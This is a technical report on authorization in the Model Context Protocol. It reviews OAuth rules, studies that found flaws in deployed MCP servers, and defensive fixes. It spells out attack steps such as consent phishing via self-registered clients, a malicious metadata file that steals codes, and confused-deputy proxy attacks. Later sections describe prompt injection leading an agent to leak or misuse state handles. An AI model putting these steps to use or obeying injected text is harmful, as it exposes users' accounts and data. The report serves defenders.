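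The token format affects how quickly revocation takes effect. If a user withdraws the assistant's access, the authorization server can immediately refuse refresh requests. But an MCP server that only checks a token's signature will accept an existing access token until it expires. With a reference token, the MCP server can check with the authorization server whether the token is still valid and reject it immediately, but this requires an extra lookup.

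Under the July revision, a client can request refresh tokens by adding `refresh_token` to the grant types in its metadata. It may also request the `offline_access` scope if the authorization server offers it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers this important for agents whose tasks continue long after the user has signed in. The authorization server can still decline to issue a refresh token, in which case the user has to return when the access token expires.

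### What the July 2026 rules leave to implementers

The July revision makes six changes to strengthen or clarify authorization, covering issuer validation, the storage of client credentials, the declaration of application type, refresh tokens, requests for additional scopes and the addresses used in discovery. It also deprecates dynamic registration. Tabata points out that none of these ideas is new to OAuth and companies with an established login system will already know most of them.

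OAuth leaves many decisions to the operator of the authorization server, including how users prove their identity and which clients to accept. MCP recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime, so a server could issue tokens that last a month, which would remove much of the advantage over a static key. Clients and servers must store tokens securely, but the rules don't require a particular storage system.

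The MCP server's developer has to decide what each scope covers and check it before running a tool. A token with `files:read` doesn't necessarily mean the employee may open every file, so the server still has to apply the employee's own permissions. Otherwise, the assistant could read folders that the employee can't. Developers can also fail to carry out the mandatory checks, and Zhou and colleagues tested deployed OAuth servers for such failures.

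OAuth also doesn't check whether an agent uses its access for the purpose the user consented to. The employee may approve access to the file store on Monday so the agent can get one presentation. On Thursday, the agent could use the same permission to read an unrelated salary spreadsheet. Every OAuth check would pass because the token is valid, the scope is sufficient and the employee is allowed to see the file. Dissanayaka argues that the agent's own software has to check whether an action still matches what the user wants.

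Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* supports all six changes but makes the broader criticism that they concern only how a client authenticates to a server. The specification doesn't cover the agent's identity, decisions about individual requests, delegation between agents or audit records. Companies can add some central control through an optional extension for managed authorization, but a developer who implements only the core rules has to build the missing parts separately.

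## What tests of real OAuth servers found

OAuth protects a user only if the authorization server and the client carry out their checks. In the second part of their May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues tested 119 deployed servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

### From 2,428 servers to 119

The census had identified 2,428 OAuth servers. A tester needs a client ID to sign in to each one, and registering by hand with every operator would have taken too long. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which left 1,118. They then excluded most of those:

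| Reason for exclusion | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicated another server | 387 |
| Required no authentication | 32 |
| Advertised a registration address that didn't exist | 50 |
| Failed to connect or complete the test | 207 |
| Kept the testers out with company access controls | 316 |
| Returned a response before the user had done anything | 7 |

The remaining 119 are probably services that let almost anyone open an account. The results can't be applied to the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration, or to the 316 that turned the testers away. Those 316 may have the same flaws, but an outsider would find them harder to reach.

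### How the tests worked

The researchers connected to each server with VS Code Copilot, an AI coding assistant that contains an MCP client, and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a web security testing tool. They wrote a plugin that grouped the messages from each sign-in. It used `state` to match the authorization request to the response, and the authorization code to match the response to the token exchange.

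At 81 of the 119 servers, the user also had to sign in to a second service, such as Notion. The plugin told the two sign-ins apart by their redirect addresses. A code for the MCP client goes to the user's computer, while a code from the second service goes to the MCP server.

Some flaws were visible in the recorded traffic, such as a sign-in request without PKCE. The plugin sent altered requests to find others, such as attempts to register a redirect address on an outside website or redeem the same authorization code twice. The researchers inspected the consent pages themselves, because software can't easily judge what a page tells the user.

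The plugin raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 and rejected 54. In 43 of the false alarms, the plugin stopped after five redirects and missed a check that the server made later. The researchers also found one flaw that the plugin missed. They therefore calculate that it detected 99.69% of flaws, but that figure leaves out any flaws that both they and the plugin missed.

For ethical reasons, the researchers used their own accounts and didn't read or change other people's data. If a full attack would have meant taking over a real person's account, they stopped after confirming the weakness and tried the remaining steps in a controlled environment, so the results count missing checks rather than successful takeovers.

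### Nine missing checks

| Flaw | What the server fails to do | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted registration | Limit the redirect addresses that an anonymous client can register | 114 (95.8%) |
| PKCE downgrade | Reject sign-ins that omit PKCE or use the weaker `plain` method | 81 (68.1%) |
| Consent page bypass | Show the user where the authorization code will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| Open redirect | Require the redirect address to match the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
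| Blind client trust | Reject client IDs that nobody has registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Layer inconsistency | Use PKCE for the second service as well as the first sign-in | 12 (10.1%) |
| Nested context pollution | Protect routing information inside `state` from changes | 7 (5.9%) |
| Code replay | Cancel an authorization code after its first use | 6 (5.0%) |
| Weak state | Use a `state` value that an attacker can't predict | 3 (2.5%) |

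These counts add up to 335, but the paper gives a total of 325 and doesn't explain the difference. It also gives the share of servers with the PKCE flaw as both 68.1% and 67.5%. The second figure is exactly 81 out of 120, so it may come from a draft that included one more server. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the overall result.

One of the paper's case studies shows why unrestricted registration matters. The MCP server gave AI coding tools access to an application's error reports, and an attacker could take over a user's access as follows:

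1. The attacker registers a client whose redirect address is on the attacker's own website, and receives a valid client ID.
2. The attacker uses this ID to create a sign-in link and persuades the user to click it.
3. The link opens the service's real sign-in page, where the user signs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token.

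PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker started the sign-in and has the correct verifier. The study led to nine CVE identifiers (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws), seven of them for unrestricted registration.

With an open redirect, an attacker can take the sign-in link of a client that the user trusts and replace its redirect address, without registering a client of their own. Of the 28 servers with this flaw, 15 accepted an address on any website. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist on the registered site.

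Another case study combines an open redirect with the PKCE flaw. An attacker could change the redirect address in a document service's sign-in link, remove the PKCE challenge and redeem the resulting code without a verifier. Requiring an exact redirect address would have stopped the attack. Zhou and colleagues present the missing PKCE check as an essential part of it, but requiring PKCE would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the link and could have added their own challenge.

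The PKCE flaw matters more when an attacker intercepts a code from someone else's sign-in. MCP clients must use PKCE, which makes an intercepted code useless to the attacker. If a client omits PKCE and the server accepts its requests anyway, the client's users are exposed.

Nested context pollution affects servers that sign the user in to a second service. Such a server has to store the address where it will send the user afterwards, and 40 of the 81 put it in `state`, which passes through the user's browser. At seven of them, an attacker could change the address and make the server forward the authorization code to the attacker's website. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and putting only a random identifier in `state`.

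The three cases of weak `state` probably also occurred in the second sign-in. VS Code Copilot generated the `state` value for the first sign-in in every test, so if its values had been predictable, the tests would have found the problem at far more than three servers.

### What the user has to approve

Most of these attacks require the user to approve a deceptive request. hi120ki calls this consent phishing in *Weaponize the MCP*. The sign-in page is real, so the user can't detect the attack by checking the web address, as they might with a fake page that asks for their password. They have to notice that they didn't start the sign-in, or that the client or redirect address is unfamiliar. On 72 of the tested servers, the consent page didn't show the redirect address.

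A second flaw can make the attack much easier. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026) covers research by Salt Labs on a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, which together serve hundreds of millions of people. All three let an attacker register a client, and each had one further weakness:

- The redirect check could let a code go to the attacker's server.
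- The attacker's website could submit the consent form for the user.
- The service could treat the user's earlier approval of an official AI integration as approval of the attacker's client.

If the user was already signed in, one click on a malicious link could have let an attacker use the service's MCP tools with the user's permissions. In some cases, those permissions covered business files, advertising tools or payments. Salt Security, the company behind Salt Labs, did not report that anyone had exploited the flaws.

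Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes similar one-click takeovers that the company reported in July and August 2025 and the vendors fixed in late September. Obsidian had therefore found before Zhou and colleagues that these flaws could be serious in practice.

### How much the 100% figure means

The finding that all 119 servers had a flaw depends partly on counting unrestricted registration as a flaw. Dynamic registration is meant to let unknown clients connect, and a new web-based client may have a redirect address on any domain. The Model Context Protocol specification recommended dynamic registration in March 2025 and still allows it. An operator who accepts any web redirect address may therefore be following the specification, and accepting only known domains would turn away some legitimate clients.

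Unrestricted registration is a weakness, as the case study shows. But even without it, 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) would have at least one flaw, because they failed to enforce PKCE, failed to show the redirect address, or both.

The consent page result also depends on how one reads the Model Context Protocol specification. It requires authorization servers to show the hostname of the redirect address, but the requirement appears in a section on client ID metadata documents. Zhou and colleagues selected servers that support dynamic registration, so it isn't clear that all 72 broke this rule, although users need to see the hostname with either method.

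Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the census, 1,118 (46.0%) advertised dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues also cite its presence on all 1,118 servers as a sign that developers choose it by default, but this is circular because they had selected those servers for that feature.

### Weaknesses older than MCP

Many of these mistakes were common before MCP existed. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, which found that 97 of 100 OAuth login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to bypass PKCE worked on 43% of the providers that supported it.

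The corresponding figure for MCP servers is 68.1%, but that is a share of all the servers tested, and the two studies chose their samples differently, so the comparison doesn't establish that MCP developers are more careless. Operators still can't assume that an established login product enforces PKCE.

Open redirects, weak `state` values and reusable codes were OAuth problems before MCP. Yaniv Balmas of Salt Security said MCP "changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow." The main change is that strangers can register clients at many more services.

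Zhou and colleagues partly blame how quickly MCP's rules changed, because many developers seem to have built only enough for clients to connect. This is plausible, since a client will connect even to a server that accepts bad requests, so developers have to test separately that the server rejects them.

### The flaw in the Python SDK

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the MCP server and the authorization server were honest. If a user connects to a malicious MCP server, the client has to protect the user. Until September 2026, clients built with MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK) could fail to do so.

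The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarizes the maintainers' security advisory. Because of the flaw, a malicious MCP server could get a client to send its authorization code, PKCE verifier and client secret to an attacker. In a test, Cycode, the security company that reported it, used the stolen credentials to get a valid access token from the real login service.

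This is a form of mix-up attack that needs no redirect between authorization servers, only a misleading metadata file:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://attacker.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://attacker.example/token"
}
```

The client opens the real sign-in page, so the user sees nothing wrong. It then sends the authorization code and PKCE verifier to the attacker's token endpoint.

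The client needs both of MCP's issuer checks here. The file passes its check because it came from `attacker.example` and lists that address as its issuer. The client can detect the mismatch only when the real login service sends its own `iss` value with the code.

*Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* (DeCock, 2026) notes that Duende IdentityServer, a login product, sends `iss` by default. Its customers only need to leave the setting on.

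Belt described this weakness in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* months before the fix. He reported it to Anthropic, which confirmed his analysis but closed the report as a duplicate. Besides the two checks, he suggested requiring every address in the metadata file to share the issuer's domain. This rule would catch the file above even if the real service didn't send `iss`, but it would also reject legitimate login services that use several domains.

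Lauber points out that OAuth already required checking the file's issuer before MCP restated the requirement in July 2026. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) reports that this version still did not validate the issuer on 31 July, three days after the new MCP revision came out. The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The maintainers released fixes on 7 September in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

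### What developers must do after upgrading

Upgrading isn't enough for a client that signs in as itself, such as a program that runs every night without a user. It has no browser sign-in, so it never receives an `iss` value to check. It already has a client secret, but the SDK can't know which authorization server issued that secret unless the developer specifies it:

```python
provider = ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
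    server_url="https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
    storage=token_storage,
    client_id="YOUR_CLIENT_ID",
    client_secret="YOUR_CLIENT_SECRET",
    issuer="https://auth.example.com",
)
```

If a developer sets `issuer`, the SDK sends the secret only when the issuer identifier in the authorization server's metadata matches that value exactly. Without the setting, the SDK still uses whichever authorization server the MCP server directs it to. According to Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials* documentation, the setting will become mandatory in version 3.0. Until then, a developer who leaves it out gets only a warning, which Python hides by default in version 1.30.0 of the SDK.

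`PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, which uses a signed statement instead of a secret, needs the same setting. The older `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` has no such setting, so developers have to replace it with one of the other two.

All developers who used a vulnerable client should delete its stored registrations once after upgrading, because old registrations aren't tied to a particular authorization server. If the client may have connected to an untrusted MCP server, they should also replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens. Replacing the secret is more urgent, because it works until someone changes it.

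The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for clients that run without a user and 6.5 for those where a person has to start the sign-in. MCP servers built with the SDK don't have the flaw, and neither do clients that connect only over stdio or supply their own tokens.

The new checks can also block legitimate sign-ins. Lauber warns that a host application may receive `iss` from the browser without passing it to the SDK. If the authorization server has advertised that it sends `iss`, the SDK will reject the response. Developers should update the code that receives the response and test a complete sign-in before releasing the upgrade.

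### Malicious programs on the user's computer

Issuer checks don't help against an impostor client that uses a legitimate authorization server. In localhost impersonation, a malicious program on the user's computer signs in under a trusted client's ID and receives the authorization code at a local address. According to a draft of the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, the program can use any port on the computer.

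This attack is harder than sending a malicious link because the user has to run the program as well as give consent. Model Context Protocol's 2025 post on client registration ranks the effort required of the attacker as medium for this reason. A running program may also be able to read the trusted client's stored tokens and skip the sign-in. Impersonating the client is most useful to the attacker when the operating system protects those tokens, or when the user hasn't yet connected the client to the service.

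Showing the redirect address on the consent page helps much more against an attacker who wants the code sent to an outside website than against a malicious program on the user's computer. That program and the real client both use a localhost address, and few users would know which port number to expect. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless treat a missing redirect address as mainly a localhost problem.

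A signed statement from the real client's developer would be stronger evidence, because an impostor would have to break into the developer's service or get through its sign-in. The operating system could also confirm a program's identity, but the 2025 post describes this as future work.

### Proposed fixes and the July 2026 rules

Zhou and colleagues published their recommendations about two months before the July revision of the specification, which covers some of them:

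| Recommendation | July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Replace dynamic registration with metadata documents | Prefers metadata documents and keeps dynamic registration as a deprecated fallback |
| Restrict redirect addresses during dynamic registration | Allows any HTTPS address, as well as addresses on the user's computer |
| Make authorization servers require PKCE and reject `plain` | Requires clients to use `S256` if they can, and refers developers to OAuth 2.1 for further security rules |
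| Show the exact redirect address | Requires the hostname and recommends a warning for clients that use only local addresses |
| Protect routing information in `state` | Recommends that clients use `state` and check it |

Metadata documents improve on open registration but don't remove the risk. HTTPS only proves which domain a document came from, although Zhou and colleagues call the documents cryptographically verifiable. An attacker can still publish a document that lists a redirect address on their own website, but they can't combine that address with a trusted client's ID.

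The revised rules for dynamic registration have a similar limit. DeCock shows how an authorization server can use the client's declared application type to reject unsuitable redirect addresses. For example, a web client has to use HTTPS, but an attacker with an ordinary HTTPS website would pass that test.

The PKCE rules protect users whose clients follow them. A client can check whether an authorization server advertises PKCE, but not whether the server would reject a request without it. Failure to enforce PKCE was the second most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' data, although they write that it was the most common. Unrestricted registration, which PKCE does not prevent, was more common. An operator with limited time should first require exact redirect addresses and restrict who can register, and then enforce PKCE.

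Operators who still need dynamic registration can follow Salt Security's advice to treat self-registered clients as untrusted and tie each approval to one client. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the specification, so any server is worth testing, whichever version of the specification it supports. With a test account, an operator can try to register a redirect address on an unrelated domain, start a sign-in without PKCE, change the redirect address in a sign-in link and redeem an authorization code twice. The server should refuse the last three. If it accepts the unrelated domain, the consent page should at least show the user where the code will go.

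## Confused-deputy attacks on MCP servers

An MCP server that accepts only valid credentials can still use its authority for the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem after an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) calls its account of the incident "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

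### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files there so that it could collect statistics on how people used the programming language. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

One customer entered `(SYSX)BILL`, the file that held Tymshare's billing records, as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to change that file, although the customer did not, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records, and Tymshare lost them.

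Hardy could find no mistake in the code that wrote the output. It had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Making the compiler reject every file in SYSX would turn away people with legitimate access to that directory, while rejecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed.

The compiler had its own authority to write in SYSX and the authority of the customer who ran it, but it had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call to choose between them. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

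Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the attack would fail without any check on file names. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the solution, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on that solution.

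MCP tool calls separate the name of an object from the permission to use it, as Tymshare's system did. A call to `read_file` passes the file's path as an argument, while the permission comes from a token in the request header or a credential stored on the server. The server's developer has to make sure the permission belongs to the person who supplied the path.

### How a proxy reuses old consent

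Many MCP servers are proxies for an existing online service, such as a payments platform, whose own login system usually doesn't accept unknown clients. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization servers, and only 27 (4%) supported dynamic client registration.

The operator of the MCP server therefore registers it with the service once, by hand, and receives a fixed client ID. The MCP server then acts as an authorization server for AI applications and lets them register automatically. This may explain why dynamic registration was much more common in the May 2026 census, where 46% of MCP servers with OAuth advertised it.

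The proxy holds its own token for the outside service, which sees the same client ID whichever AI application the user has chosen.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack on this arrangement that requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and uses it to skip later consent pages.
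- The proxy doesn't get the user's consent for each MCP client before sending the user to the outside service.

The attack works as follows:

1. The user connects a trusted AI application through the proxy and approves access at the outside service.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, using a redirect address on the attacker's website, and sends the user a sign-in link.
3. The user clicks the link. The outside service recognizes the proxy's client ID and the cookie, so it doesn't ask for consent.
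4. The service sends an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token.
5. The proxy issues its own authorization code and sends it to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for an MCP access token and can now call the proxy's tools as the user.

The attacker never obtains the outside service's token. The proxy keeps the token and uses it to carry out the attacker's tool calls. The outside service accepts the proxy's requests because the user approved the proxy.

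### Per-client consent

The Model Context Protocol requires proxies to ask users for consent themselves, separately for each MCP client. The proxy records the client IDs each user has approved and checks that record before sending the browser to the outside service. The attacker's newly registered client isn't in the record, so the user sees a consent page before the old approval can take effect.

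The consent page must show the client's name, redirect address and requested permissions. If the proxy stores approvals in a cookie, the cookie must identify the approved client. Otherwise, the attacker's client could reuse the user's approval of a different client.

An operator can also make the attack harder by limiting which clients can register. Obsidian found that some servers accept only redirect addresses on the user's computer, in known desktop applications or on approved domains. This works best if the operator knows which clients its customers use.

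Consent is still needed when client ID metadata documents replace dynamic registration, because attackers can publish these documents too. Obsidian expects the documents to help by letting services build MCP into their own products without a proxy, but only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported them.

### Attacks that get around the consent page

Square, a payments company, had a consent page on its MCP server, but Obsidian found a way around it. An attacker could start a sign-in, approve the consent page in their own browser and copy the link to the next page, which was on Square's main login service. The attacker could then send that link to the victim.

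A victim who had already authorized Square's MCP server only had to click the link. The login service skipped its consent page, and the MCP server sent the authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker could then read the merchant's transaction history and bank account details.

The MCP server had checked that someone approved the client, but not that the same person completed the sign-in. To prevent this, a proxy can set a cookie in the browser when the user approves the client and tie it to the `state` value for that sign-in. When the browser returns from the outside service, the proxy checks that the cookie matches the `state` value. The victim's browser doesn't have the attacker's cookie, so the proxy refuses to issue a code.

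The Model Context Protocol forbids the proxy from setting the cookie until the user has approved the client. Otherwise, an attacker's link could put a valid cookie in the victim's browser and bypass the consent page. Each `state` value must also work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

An attacker may still be able to place their own cookie in the victim's browser. Obsidian demonstrated this with the MCP server of Wix, a website-building company. The attack assumes control of a Wix subdomain, which Obsidian simulated on its own computer. A server can prevent this by giving its cookie a name that starts with `__Host-`, because browsers don't let a subdomain set such a cookie for the main site.

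Square's first repair restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but clients registered before the change still worked. Operators who tighten their registration rules should also check or delete existing registrations.

Obsidian describes another case, at an unnamed company, in which the attacker didn't need to register a client. The company's login service treated the MCP server as a trusted client and never asked for consent. The MCP server also put the redirect address in `state`, where an attacker could change it. A proxy may be unsafe even if it doesn't meet all four conditions for vulnerability in the official guidance.

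Flaws in shared software can affect many proxies at once. FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers, had two such flaws:

- GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes a possible account takeover when a FastMCP server acted as a proxy for a login service such as Microsoft Entra. Version 2.13.0 fixed it in October 2025.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the proxy didn't properly verify consent when the user returned from GitHub. GitHub skips its consent page for clients that the user has already authorized. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw.

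The GitHub flaw appears similar to Square's, because both servers failed to check consent at the end of the sign-in. It affected versions released after the first fix, so developers still using 2.13.0 were exposed.

### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, the client sends the MCP server a token for the outside service, and the server forwards it. This lets the developer avoid obtaining and storing a separate token, but MCP forbids it.

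Token passthrough lets users bypass the MCP server's own controls, although the outside service still applies their permissions. For example, an MCP server for a customer database might limit each employee to 50 records an hour and remove phone numbers from the results. If the server accepts tokens issued for the database, an employee can send the same token directly to the database and get every record they have permission to see, including the phone numbers.

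The logs also become less useful for investigating incidents, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The MCP server may not be able to read a token that another service issued, so it can't tell which client sent the token. The database's log may attribute a request to the user or client named in the token, even though the MCP server sent the request.

Someone who steals a database token could also send it through the MCP server. If the database trusts requests from the server's network address, the thief gains access that the token alone might not provide. The database may also rely on the MCP server to check tokens.

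A server that accepts tokens issued for other services is unsafe even if it doesn't forward them, because a token from a less trusted service could give access to the server. The audience check prevents this only if the authorization server issues each token for the right recipient. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) reports that FastMCP's proxy ignored the server address in the client's request and issued tokens for a shared base address. A token a user obtained for one MCP server could therefore work at another with the same base address. FastMCP 2.14.2 fixed this.

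The unnamed company in Obsidian's research also used passthrough. Its MCP access token contained the user's name and an access key, which an attacker could use to call the company's backend directly. It would have been safer to keep the backend credential on the MCP server and give the client a token that worked only there.

On-behalf-of authentication also keeps the backend token away from the client, which therefore has to go through the MCP server's checks.

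### Servers that cannot tell callers apart

A server may also obtain access to a backend once and then use it for every caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. In one example, an MCP server for the messaging service Slack authenticates at startup with a powerful token. Anyone who can call the server's tools can then read or post messages without having that token.

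Huang and colleagues collected the code of 6,137 MCP servers from public sources. They wrote a program called MCPAuthChecker, which analyses each server in three stages:

1. It finds the code that runs when a client calls each tool. Developers register tools in different ways, and the program recognizes seven of them.
2. It uses CodeQL, a tool for analysing source code, to follow the path from the call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. It looks for an authorization check along that path.
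3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server and calls the tool. If the operation succeeds without a new authorization step, the program concludes that the existing authorization is enough to run the tool.

The results, added up from the paper's breakdown by category, were:

| Result | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| Authorization happens once and the server reuses it | 242 |
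| Checks while running are partial or rely on stored state | 1,639 |
| At least one of these problems | 2,846 |
| Secure | 2,554 |

The paper's headline figure is that 2,846 of the 6,137 servers (46.4%) were insecure. The counts for the three problems add up to more than that, 3,160, presumably because some servers had more than one problem. But the insecure and secure servers total only 5,400, leaving 737 without a reported result. Of the 5,400, 52.7% were insecure.

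#### How reliable the result is

Huang and colleagues tested MCPAuthChecker on 100 randomly chosen projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. Its recall for authorization was 92.30% in the Python projects and 90.10% in the others. When it misses an authorization check, it may label a safe server insecure. False positives, which were below 5% in both groups, would tend to make it label insecure servers safe.

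The paper doesn't separately report how well the program distinguishes a check tied to the caller from one that relies on stored state. Making this distinction is harder than finding a check, and the classification of the largest group of insecure servers depends on it.

The study also examined code rather than live deployments. It assumes that a user has already authorized the server and that an attacker can send it requests. Some of these servers may run behind a login system or on a private network, which their code wouldn't reveal.

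It is debatable whether a single-user local server counts as insecure. A developer might run a GitHub server on her laptop over stdio, with a token that the server reads at startup and uses for every call. Only her host can reach that server, so asking her to authenticate again would add little security.

MCPAuthChecker would probably still classify her server as insecure, because it tests local and remote servers through the same proxy, mcp-remote, and looks for authorization on each call. This is too strict for her current setup, but it identifies a risk if she later puts the server online for her team. The same code would then use her GitHub token for everyone, much as Hardy's compiler became unsafe when Tymshare changed its permissions.

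The 46.4% is therefore better understood as an estimate of how many servers would be unsafe to share without further protection. Huang and colleagues have more direct evidence of serious flaws. Of the 87 popular MCP-related projects they examined, eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Other people had already reported two of these, and developers had fixed a third.

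#### Tying authorization to the caller

Huang and colleagues recommend that servers tie authorization to the caller instead of storing it for the whole server. Their sample code does this during the `initialize` handshake and creates a session for each connection. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed both the handshake and sessions, so servers that use it must verify the caller's token on every request.

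The sample code also compares a client name with a stored client ID. This would be weak protection if the caller could choose the name, as MCP clients can when they send their own names. The server should take the caller's identity from a token it has verified.

Even a server that identifies each caller can send a reply to the wrong one. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes such a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript SDK. If a developer reused one server object and its transport for several clients, one client could receive another's data. The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and 1.26.0 fixed it.

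### From session IDs to state handles

Servers on older revisions of MCP can give a client a session ID, which the client sends in a header with later requests so the server can link them. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server might also accept the ID as proof of who the user is.

Fogel (2026) reports in *Valid, But Never Issued* that the MCP server for Grafana, a platform for monitoring computer systems, accepted session IDs it had never issued. A caller could make up an ID in the right format and use it to call tools. The server then sent requests to Grafana with its own service-account token. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, tested this in a controlled environment.

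Grafana acknowledged that it had released the server without authentication for callers, but considered adding authentication an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix. Version 1.1.0, released on 10 August 2026, lets the owner require a token. The setting is optional, so a server may remain open if its owner installs the update without turning the setting on.

The July revision of MCP removed protocol sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a state handle, an identifier that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. For example, a server might create a handle for an employee's expense report and receive it in the next call:

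```json
{
  "name": "add_expense",
  "arguments": {
    "report_id": "rpt_V8nK3xQz71LmT4",
    "amount": 240
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol favors handles over hidden session state because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another. But this visibility also makes the handle easier to leak. Backslash Security points out that, unlike the old session ID, the handle is in the conversation. Someone might find it in a shared chat or use a prompt injection to get the agent to reveal it.

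If the server treats the handle as proof of identity, anyone who has it can read or change the employee's report. MCP therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends that a server store the report under both the user's ID and the handle:

`<user_id>:<handle>`

The server takes the user ID from the verified token, not from the tool's arguments. If a colleague sends the employee's handle with his own token, the server looks for a report under the colleague's user ID and finds nothing. Random handles that expire add some protection, but they don't replace this check.

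Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker could read a handle or plant one in a conversation. He calls such a handle "a valid credential", but this is true only if the server doesn't check whom it belongs to. If the server does check, an attacker can't use an employee's stolen handle without her token, and the server rejects a handle from the attacker's account when it arrives with her token. The check can't stop injected text from making the employee's own agent misuse her handle.

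A handle that worked for anyone would resemble one of Hardy's capabilities, because it would both identify the report and grant access to it. However, a capability-based operating system keeps programs from forging capabilities, while an MCP handle is plain text that passes through a conversation, where other people and programs may be able to copy it.

### Deputy problems in each connection mode

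The connection mode determines who can get the server to use authority that they don't have themselves:

| First-hop mode | Who can misuse the server's authority | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Anyone who can reach the server | A backend credential that reaches only public data |
| Static key | Anyone with the key, including colleagues with less access of their own | A separate key for each user |
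| Managed identity | Any user of an agent that has the identity | Separate agents and identities for groups with different access |
| OAuth | An attacker whose client benefits from old consent, or a user with less access than the server | Per-client consent, audience checks and the user's own permissions at the backend |

State handles have the same limits. An open server has no user ID to store with the handle. When several people share a key or managed identity, storing that identity with the handle blocks outsiders but doesn't distinguish between the people who share it.

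Signing in to an MCP server with OAuth doesn't guarantee that the backend applies the user's permissions. MCP Dataverse's *Managed Identity* describes a shared MCP server for Dataverse, Microsoft's business-data service. Each person signs in with their own Entra account, but the server calls Dataverse with its own managed identity. A salesperson who isn't allowed to see contracts in Dataverse could read them through the MCP server, unless the server adds its own check or its identity also lacks access.

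A caller may be allowed to use an MCP server but not to have the server's credential. In the Azure MCP Server flaw from March 2026, an attacker could redirect a request and capture the managed identity's token. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26118* describes the attacker as authorized, so requiring callers to sign in would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

Grafana's MCP server had a similar flaw, but attackers didn't need to sign in to exploit it. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) calls it a confused-deputy flaw. A caller could put a different address in a request header, and the server would send its service-account token there. Version 0.17.1 fixed this in July.

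The July fix stopped the server from sending its token to other addresses, but callers could still choose where the server sent requests and read the replies. In August, Fogel's team used this to reach a test service on an internal network through the server's access to that network. Grafana released a separate fix, and Fogel recommends that owners allow requests only to approved Grafana addresses and give the service account only the permissions its tools need.

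## Over-broad access and manipulated agents

An MCP server can verify every token, keep its callers' access separate and still carry out a harmful request, because the credential may allow more than the task needs. A person might never use the extra access, but an agent might if it reads text in which a stranger has planted a prompt injection.

### How a credential comes to allow too much

Some servers define wildcard scopes, such as `files:*` or `admin:*`. A client that only needs to read one folder has to ask for full control of the files because the server offers no narrower scope.

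A client may also request every scope because it doesn't know which one it needs. When a server refuses a request that has no token, it should name the required scope. If it doesn't, Model Context Protocol advises the client to request everything in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata file:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
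  "scopes_supported": ["files:read", "files:write", "files:delete", "users:admin"]
}
```

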